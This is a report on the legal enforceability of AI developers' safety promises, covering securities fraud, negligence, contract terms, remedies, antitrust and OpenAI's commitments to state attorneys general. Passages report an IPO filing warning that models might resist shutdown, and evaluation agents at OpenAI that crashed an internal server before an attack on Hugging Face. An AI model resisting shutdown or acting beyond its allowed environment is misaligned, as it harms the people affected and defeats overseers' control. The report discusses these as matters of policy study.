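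Enforcement depends heavily on whether the company stated a fact that someone could disprove. After Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers, investors sued Ford, alleging that it had known of the danger while advertising its commitment to quality and safety. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. It regarded the statements as puffery, meaning claims so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

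Massey Energy, a coal company, also said it put safety first, but it published an injury rate as well and compared it favourably with the rest of the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Unlike Ford's slogans, the injury rate was a specific claim that investors could try to disprove. They alleged that the rate understated injuries and that the company had routinely broken safety rules. A federal judge let the case go forward in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

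An AI developer that says it "takes safety seriously" is in a similar position to Ford. If a developer falsely says that outside testers tried 100 times to defeat its safeguards and failed every time, its position is closer to Massey's.

The loss requirement seriously limits investors' ability to enforce safety promises. If a company skips an expensive test, releases its model early and makes more money, its investors have lost nothing. They can sue only after something goes wrong and the share price falls. Even then, any damages go to the investors and not to the people who were hurt.

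### What changes when a developer sells shares

Rule 10b-5 already applies to private companies that sell shares, but an initial public offering (IPO) makes lawsuits much easier. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. Federal law shields some forecasts from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings, but not those made in connection with an IPO.

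Anthropic filed its registration document publicly on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Google's parent company and Meta had been listed for years. OpenAI had not yet listed, but the newspaper expected it to be the industry's next major listing.

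Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. These warnings would make it hard for investors to argue after a disaster that they hadn't been told of the risks. But a company can still mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, which reduced that danger.

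The filing made fewer promises about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside evaluators with continuing, employee-level access) but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. On the day of the listing, however, Dario Amodei made a much stronger promise. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure.

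This promise would be difficult to enforce because it depends on what Anthropic believes. Courts treat a statement of belief as false if the speaker doesn't hold that belief, and the statement can also be misleading if the speaker leaves out important facts about the basis for it. An investor would therefore need evidence such as an internal message in which executives admitted they lacked confidence in a model but decided to release it anyway. The 200 or more employees who see Anthropic's full Risk Reports might be able to provide such evidence. Anthropic's decision eleven days later to delay its next model is consistent with the promise.

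### Promises as evidence of carelessness

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. No one needs to have relied on the company's promise, or even heard it. A published safety policy can still help show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Working radio receivers would have picked up a weather warning, but the tugs had none. Their owner argued that most tug operators didn't supply radios either. The court held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

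*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that doesn't test whether its models help with weapons will struggle to call its conduct reasonable if most other developers do. But a court can still decide that all developers should have tested, even if none did, especially if the burden of testing is small compared with the harm it could prevent.

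Courts usually treat a company's own policy similarly. Breaking the policy isn't automatically negligence, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to set low standards. But the policy can show that the company recognised a danger, knew of a precaution and could afford to take it. A developer that followed a demanding policy can cite it in its defence.

Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 accused OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and other wrongs over ChatGPT's responses to people who were suicidal or delusional, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. These cases have an identifiable victim and a record of the conversation, both of which might be missing after a catastrophe.

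### Why negligence works badly for catastrophes

Causation would be hard to prove. Suppose a terrorist used several models, some textbooks and a stolen laboratory sample to make a biological weapon. A victim's family would have to show that one developer's carelessness made a difference. The developer could reply that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere, or that the attacker's crime was the real cause. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm done by outsiders, and they want AI developers to have similar responsibility.

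A developer may also be unable to pay damages. US transport officials value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million, so a disaster that killed 10 million people would cause about $130 trillion in harm. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, which would cover less than 2% of that sum even if the company kept its full value after the disaster. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the expected harm would be $130 billion, but the company's expected liability could not exceed $2 billion. A $10 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be an excellent investment for society, but it would cost the company at least five times the expected liability it avoided.

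Insurance can help pay victims, but it doesn't remove this gap. Kierans and colleagues describe how the US limits nuclear operators' liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. The limit helps victims get paid quickly, but the damage from an accident can exceed it.

People normally have to suffer harm before they can claim damages for negligence. Four nonprofit groups are trying to get around this by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to order a business to stop a practice. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, they ask a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They mainly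 argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, so their case doesn't depend on a broken promise.

To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well be allowed to sue. Persuading a judge to halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers will be much harder. A court would have to decide how dangerous future models are and when development could safely restart, and legislatures usually give that kind of decision to a regulator.

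### Do these laws reward vague promises?

If companies are liable mainly for statements that someone can disprove, a cautious lawyer will tell them to make fewer of them. xAI's limit on lying was a number, so critics could point to an apparent breach within a week. If xAI had promised only to "value honesty", critics would have had nothing to measure. The 2026 Accord is also a poor basis for a deception or fraud case, because in it companies "believe" that they "should" adopt controls.

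Frank warnings can create a similar problem. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofit groups support their case with statements by Sam Altman and Amodei about the chance of disaster. The groups would have had less to quote if the executives had kept quiet.

The objection is strongest for securities fraud. Courts routinely dismiss cases based on vague statements, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. But a company must disclose its main risks when it goes public, so leaving out a known danger can create liability. This gives a developer some reason to be frank about its risks, but not to promise any particular safeguard.

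The FTC's "net impression" test for deception partly answers the objection, because a company that surrounds a weak promise with confident advertising about safety may still mislead its customers. But the test can't turn a vague aim into a duty to run a particular safety evaluation, because no reasonable customer would have understood the aim that way.

The objection is weakest for negligence, because a company that promises nothing still has to take reasonable care. The owner of the *T.J. Hooper* was held liable for not providing a working radio, even though it had not promised one. A developer with no safety policy may even be worse off in court, since it has no record of careful decisions to show the jury. But negligence law can't fully offset the incentive to be vague, because it works so badly for catastrophes.

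Vagueness also hurts a company commercially. A bank or hospital that must justify its choice of supplier learns little from "we prioritise safety", and can ask for a specific contract term instead. The public lacks that bargaining power, but legislatures can help by requiring companies to publish specific policies. California's SB 53 partly does this, and also penalises certain false statements about those policies.

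Until more laws do this, developers can limit their legal exposure without becoming vague by separating facts from plans. A company can check a precise factual statement before publishing it, such as "Outside testers made 100 attempts to defeat this model's safeguards in November 2026, and none succeeded." It can also make a promise that explains how its plans may change, such as "We will repeat this test every six months and announce any change to that schedule 30 days in advance." Publishing both gives the FTC and the company's investors something to enforce, and the company risks little if it does what it says.

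## Drafting a contract that binds an AI developer

Laws on deception, fraud and negligence can punish a developer for misleading or hurting people, but they rarely make it do what it promised. A contract can, because the person who received the promise may ask a court to order the developer to keep it or to pay what it was worth. But publishing a safety policy usually doesn't create a contract with anyone.

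### Why a published policy is usually not a contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, reasonably definite terms and consideration, which is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A typical frontier safety policy falls short on almost all of these. It is addressed to the whole world, so no particular person can claim to have received the promise. Nobody gives the developer anything in exchange. Terms such as "appropriate" safeguards may be too vague for a judge to apply. The developer also keeps the right to change the text, and courts often do not recognize a promise that one side can cancel at will.

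Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA in 2001, despite a privacy policy on its website. Passengers sued for breach of contract, and in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004) a federal court in North Dakota dismissed the claim. It held that broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts. The passengers also hadn't claimed to have read the policy, and they had suffered no loss that contract law compensates. Someone who sued Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause would face the same objections.

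Employees have a better argument, because courts in many states treat some promises in staff handbooks as binding, though the employer may be able to withdraw them later. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, even if the condition it named has never occurred. Anthropic similarly dropped its pledge over a competitive situation that it said had not yet arisen.

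### When reliance makes a promise binding

Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise even if the developer received nothing in return for it. The usual test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that many US courts follow. It requires that the developer made a promise it should reasonably have expected someone to act on, that someone did act on it, and that enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

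*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) shows how specific the promise has to be. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details. For months, Yahoo ignored her requests to remove them. Then its director of communications phoned her and promised to personally take her statements to the department that removed such profiles, which would "take care of it". Barnes said she relied on this and waited, but nothing happened for about two months.

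A federal appeals court let her pursue a claim based on that promise, without deciding whether she should win. It said that the promise had to be as clear as one that could form a contract, and that neither a general policy of monitoring content nor an attempt to help her would have been enough. The court added that Yahoo could easily avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

A promise to a whole community is harder to enforce. General Motors obtained tax relief from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan after talking about jobs at its Willow Run plant, and later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered the company to keep the work there. In 1993 an appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that companies seeking tax relief normally talk this way and that General Motors had made no promise.

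An AI developer's website will therefore rarely support an estoppel claim. The claim would be stronger if the developer's chief executive wrote to a named evaluator, "You will have 30 days with our next model before we release it," and the evaluator then hired three specialists for the job. But even if the evaluator wins, the court may limit the remedy to what justice requires. It might award the specialists' wages and leave the model untested. An evaluator who wants the test itself would be better off with a signed contract.

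### Choosing the other party

The best counterparty wants the safeguard, would notice if it were missing, and would enforce it even if doing so became expensive. However, every candidate has some reason not to enforce it.

| Counterparty | What it can give in exchange | Why it might enforce | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Payment | A faulty or withdrawn model would disrupt its business | It cares mostly about its own use of the model |
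| Investor | Capital | A disaster could wipe out its investment | An early release could make it richer |
| Insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | It pays the claims | It pays only up to a ceiling |
| Cloud provider | Computing power | It may share the blame for a disaster | It earns more when the developer trains and sells more |
| Evaluator | Testing | Its reputation depends on real access | It needs the developer's goodwill, and often its fees |
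| Government | Purchases, secret intelligence | It answers for public safety | Its priorities change, and it may want the model itself |
| Rival developer | The same promise in return | It loses ground if the other side cheats | It may want to cheat too, and antitrust law limits the deal |

The conflicts of interest can be large. Microsoft supplies computing power to OpenAI and owns roughly 27% of the company, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture for work as an evaluator at $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture would risk losing about $200 million a year by being a difficult evaluator.

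Customers are more independent, and the new state laws give them a reason to act. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. But a small customer has to accept the developer's standard terms.

Each party to the contract has to give consideration. Courts rarely ask whether an exchange was fair, but they may disregard a token dollar that nobody bargained for. The safest approach is to put the safety duty in a contract that the developer already needs, such as one for computing power or insurance.

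*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that government authorises and supervises. In return, they would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models, which a legislature could offer but a private party could not. This protection is a strong inducement, but victims of misuse would lose claims against the developer. The bargain makes sense only if the oversight prevents more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would.

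### Stating the duty and detecting a breach

The main duty could read:

"Before anyone outside the Company can use a Covered Model, the Developer will give the Evaluator 30 consecutive days of access to it, with refusals and misuse filters switched off."

The definition of "Covered Model" matters as much as the number of days. Ball points out that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, so they could avoid a duty that covers each "new model" by calling every release an update. Google relied on a similar distinction to explain its Deep Think launch. A contract could cover any version that has received more than a fixed amount of extra training since the last test, or that scores much higher on a named benchmark. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model. A contract can do something similar by binding the developer, its parent and every affiliate that trains or sells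 models, and having each of them sign.

The evaluator also needs to know when a model exists. The contract could require the developer to notify the evaluator when it starts a large training run and again 45 days before release. It could also require a named officer to certify every three months that no untested Covered Model is in use outside the company. A false certificate might even support a fraud claim.

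If a confidentiality clause bars an evaluator from telling anyone what it saw, the evaluator can discover a breach but do little about it. The contract should let the evaluator report a breach to regulators and to anyone else with a right to enforce the duty. It should also let the evaluator publish whether a test took place.

### Who may sue

Suppose the developer skips the test and the model helps someone attack a hospital. The hospital never signed the contract, so it can enforce it only as a third-party beneficiary. California's Supreme Court set out three requirements for this in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract. Providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, not just a result they knew would follow. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

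Courts worry about how many people could sue. The Rensselaer Water Company had a contract with a city to supply water, including to the city's fire hydrants. When a warehouse burned down, its owner claimed the company had failed to provide enough pressure. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 1928, partly because a company that promised to supply a city with water would otherwise risk crushing liability to everyone in the city. A catastrophe caused by AI could produce far more claimants than a fire.

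Most commercial contracts avoid the question by stating that only the parties may enforce them. This keeps claims predictable and makes insurance cheaper. It also lets the parties settle a dispute or amend the contract without the consent of outsiders, which they might otherwise need once those outsiders had relied on their rights. An evaluator could reasonably share these concerns, since a contract that exposed it to millions of lawsuits would put it out of business.

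A contract can give one or two named outsiders a right to enforce the duty but no right to damages. For example, it could let a university and a public-interest group each demand the test. The developer would then know who might sue it and wouldn't face unlimited claims. The enforcers would need money for lawyers, so the contract should make the developer pay their costs if they win.

A developer could also sign several contracts. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests this as a way for a company to make a believable promise to an AI system that has no legal right to sue. The company would sign a separate contract with each of several trusted people. Each would do something in return, so that the contract has consideration, and could sue if the company broke it. The same method could protect the public or people not yet born. If a developer made the same testing promise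 to ten organisations in separate contracts, it could not escape by settling with one of them, though the other nine could still decide not to sue.

### Court or arbitration

Arbitration lets the parties choose an arbitrator who understands AI, and it is often faster than going to court. Under a 1958 treaty, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards, which helps if the developer moves abroad. But arbitration is usually private, appeals are very limited, and an arbitrator can't jail or fine anyone for contempt.

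Secrecy is the most serious drawback of arbitration for a safety promise, so the contract should require the parties to publish the award with only dangerous technical details removed. It should also let the evaluator go straight to court for an urgent order, since appointing arbitrators could take longer than releasing a model.

### A skipped test and a $500,000 loss

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and hopes to "formalize over time" its voluntary steps. A contract is one way to formalize them, and how much it added to the voluntary steps would depend largely on its remedies clause.

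In a hypothetical contract, a developer promises an evaluator 30 days of access to a model before release and a $500,000 fee for testing it. The developer skips the test, releases the model a month early and makes an extra $60 million, while the evaluator loses only its fee.

| Remedy | Where it leaves the developer | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages of $500,000 | $59.5 million ahead | The evaluator's loss is tiny |
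| Fixed sum of $100 million | $40 million behind | A court may refuse to enforce it |
| Fixed sum of $6 million | $54 million ahead | It is too small to deter |
| $100 million held by a neutral agent until the test is done | About $59.3 million ahead if the test takes place a month late | The developer gets the money back |
| Court order to test before release | No gain from skipping | The evaluator has to get the order in time |
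| Stop right | No gain from skipping | Its holder may give in or abuse it |

Courts set ordinary damages to put the evaluator in the financial position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. These damages don't take away the developer's profit, and courts don't normally add punitive damages for a breach of contract. The award could be less than $500,000, because the evaluator saved the cost of running the test. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in the US, so a sensible evaluator might not sue.

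Setting a fixed sum in the contract, known as liquidated damages, avoids arguments about the size of the loss. A sum of $100 million would also make the breach unprofitable. But US courts generally enforce a fixed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. If its main purpose is to punish a breach, they treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The developer would point out that $100 million is 200 times the fee. The evaluator could reply that its reputation had suffered and that its loss was hard to measure, but that probably wouldn't justify such a large sum. The danger to the public might justify it, but that isn't the evaluator's own loss.

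Courts can uphold a large sum if it is reasonable for the size of the deal. In 1997, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a $550 million fee for abandoning the merger of two telephone companies on that basis. Who the developer contracts with also matters. Courts have enforced daily charges against contractors who finish public roads late, because the harm to the public is real but hard to price. A government could similarly justify a larger sum for a skipped test than a private evaluator could.

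English courts are more willing to enforce agreed damages. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator hadn't shown that it lost £85, because the charge wasn't out of all proportion to its legitimate interest in having drivers obey the time limit. An evaluator might argue that it has a legitimate interest in testing models before the public can use them, but it still couldn't be sure that a court would enforce a $100 million charge.

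A drafter can base the payment on costs the evaluator would face. If an emergency test after release might cost $4 million, and extra staff and public warnings another $2 million, a fixed sum of $6 million is much easier to defend. Holding the money in escrow, with a neutral agent, would let the evaluator start at once without having to collect from an unwilling developer. Escrow does not by itself make a penalty enforceable, because courts look at what a clause does and not only at its form. Holding $100 million and returning it after the test is less like a penalty, but at an 8% annual return, a month's delay would cost the developer only about $670,000.

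Specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised, removes the developer's reason to skip the test. If a court orders the developer to provide access before release, the developer can't gain a month by refusing. Courts usually reserve such orders for cases where money would be inadequate compensation, and the loss of a pre-release test fits that description well. They can issue these orders against very large companies, even when complying is very expensive. In 2001 a Delaware court made the meat producer Tyson complete a multibillion-dollar takeover that it had tried to abandon.

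Timing is harder because a court could order the developer to suspend online access to a model it has already released, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The evaluator therefore needs the 45 days' notice. Before issuing an urgent order, a court can also require the evaluator to provide security to cover the developer's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the delay could cost the developer $60 million, a small evaluator couldn't provide full security. The contract can set a low amount in advance, although a judge may not accept it.

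A stop right avoids much of this difficulty by making someone's approval a condition of release. For example, the cloud provider could agree not to offer the model to the public until it receives the evaluator's certificate. A developer that skips the test gets no certificate and has to go to court if it thinks that is unfair. The evaluator must also be a party to the cloud contract, because otherwise the provider and the developer could agree to drop the condition.

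The holder of a stop right could misuse it, perhaps to demand a higher fee. The contract should therefore limit the grounds for refusal, such as a missing test or 40 successful attacks in 100 runs, and allow a very quick appeal. The best package for this developer would combine the stop right with a clause allowing specific performance, and $6 million in escrow in case both fail.

### Amendment, exit and change of control

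The parties to an ordinary contract can change it whenever they both agree. This is risky here because an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may agree to a weaker test. The contract could require that any amendment have the consent of one of the named enforcers and 60 days' public notice. Amendments should also not apply to a model already in training, since that is when the developer will most want an easier rule.

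The exit clause should stop the developer from leaving just before a test. A year's notice would help, and so would a rule that the duty to allow testing continues for every model whose training began before the exit. Even so, a bankrupt company can often reject a contract with continuing duties on both sides, and the evaluator would then have only a claim for money.

Companies also merge, create subsidiaries and sell assets, and a buyer of the model's weights isn't automatically bound by the seller's promises. The developer should therefore promise not to transfer the weights to anyone, including an affiliate, who hasn't signed the same terms. Its parent company should guarantee this duty. SpaceX's appearance at a White House meeting about a pledge that Musk had signed for xAI illustrates the need for such a clause.

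### What rivals may agree on

A contract between developers is appealing because each could slow down without letting the others overtake it, but it raises an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn some agreements "per se", without considering any justification, and these usually include deals between rivals to limit output.

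*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and the most risk if they sign a formal pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

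Clear commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pact between rival AI developers work, but they also make it easier to attack under antitrust law because they are good evidence of an agreement. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe private plaintiffs three times the plaintiffs' losses. A pact that breaks antitrust law would also be of little use, because a court won't normally order a company to keep it.

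Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that prevents a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk have no part in the market. That view is untested, so a cautious company lawyer would avoid relying on it.

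Rivals can do a good deal without agreeing on pace:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One developer slows down by its own decision | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals share technical details of attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and product plans |
| Rivals pay for joint safety research | Usually moderate or low, if each still sets its own timetable |
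| Each contracts separately with the same evaluator, about its own models only | Moderate |
| Rivals jointly limit training compute or release dates | High |

The second row reflects a policy statement on cybersecurity that the federal antitrust agencies issued in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls it a useful model but says it does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. For joint research, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law gives only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in time owe only actual damages instead of triple damages.

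The fourth row needs care because separate contracts can still amount to a conspiracy. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, knowing the chain had proposed them to the others too. Developers are safer if each contract makes sense on its own and doesn't depend on who else signs.

### The exemption that developers wanted

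In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

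Four consumers soon used those endorsements as evidence. By 20 September, they had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, alleging an agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs will need more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone doesn't adequately suggest an agreement. Still, the case gives executives a reason to talk less openly about slowing down.

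Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption was sought. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety measures. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July was narrower still. It would protect only the sharing of information about threats, so it would not legalise an agreement on the pace of development.

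Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq reports that his department was considering new guidance. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and a public inquiry that opened in February 2026 had produced no replacement by the summer.

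Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although the Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name them. Several preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. One worried that agencies would start excusing harm to competition for the sake of all sorts of social goals. Another thought the government should simply regulate frontier models in advance.

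A review letter is probably the best available step for a modest agreement, such as a shared testing standard. It offers much less reassurance for an agreement on the pace of development, because consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. A full antitrust exemption would solve that problem, but it would only permit developers to make a deal. They would still need clear duties and remedies, and Congress would have given up some protection against collusion before seeing the terms. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a specified threshold, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

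### Contract as a second step

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes contracts as an interim step toward a statute. First, a developer would publish the names of the people who can stop a dangerous project, how long each new generation of models took to build, and how long outsiders took to check it. It could do this alone, without slowing down. The second step is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and the third is the statute.

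The outsider would lead a team inside the developer with the same access as employees. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The team would raise a concern with a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. It would have the right to stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set capability level, and AI agents working outside a closed test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with bank supervision, noting that the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could expel them by agreement long before statute took over that role.

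The proposal fixes a weakness in current plans for embedded evaluators, who can observe and report but have no power to stop anything. But it leaves much of the drafting undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues list questions the contract must answer, such as what evidence justifies a stop, how long it lasts and how a developer can appeal. They would let only the independent body extend an emergency stop, yet their outline for that body gives it no power to stop anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

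Antitrust law could be a bigger obstacle. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the stops on training and release to take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind. This condition makes commercial sense, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had agreed to limit output. When Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss competition, they cover the burden on smaller developers but not this risk. A developer could avoid most of the risk by accepting the stop right independently of other developers, but it would then face the competitive disadvantage that the condition was meant to prevent.

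Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the contract, their second step, "binds least when it matters most", because a developer that could lose years of work if it has to stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They want the contract to address each of these, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require supervision as a condition of doing business. This would make it harder for a developer that needs a particular cloud provider to withdraw. But a developer with its own data centres and plenty of cash could still do so, and they accept that only a statute could bind it.

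## How safety terms in real contracts have held up

AI developers have rarely put safety promises into binding agreements, so there are few cases to learn from. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two state governments.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case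 means everyone. The public therefore had, unusually, a representative whose cooperation OpenAI needed.

OpenAI gave up its first plan. Under the second, the nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's terms, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors of the nonprofit:

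- The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair can't be a director of the business but may attend all of its board meetings and see what its directors see on safety.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The Attorney General gets a copy.
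- When the business's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

The last term is much stricter than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation normally owe.

OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the Attorney General's written consent, and a San Francisco court decides any dispute. But the agreement gives nobody else a right to enforce it and sets no penalty for a breach. The Attorney General gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a new mission for the business. He can't veto either change, but he could use that time to go to court under charity law. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board is free to give up.

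### What happened when the promises were tested

The committee has used its powers at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calls this encouraging but notes the lack of detail about when and why the committee acted.

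The report assesses 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and rates only five as clearly kept. It presumes that OpenAI kept another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach, and rates three as potentially broken. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The advocacy groups aren't neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. But anyone else would also have difficulty checking whether OpenAI kept its commitments, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and nothing about its regular meetings with the attorneys general is public.

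One of the commitments not yet due required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who didn't also sit on the board of the business. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics published that October, dismisses this as the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. OpenAI did what it had promised, so the critics' complaint is about the terms the attorneys general accepted.

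The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but said there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack. These were safety and security decisions, so any director involved should have considered only the mission. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the business. A power to halt a release also does little to prevent damage during testing.

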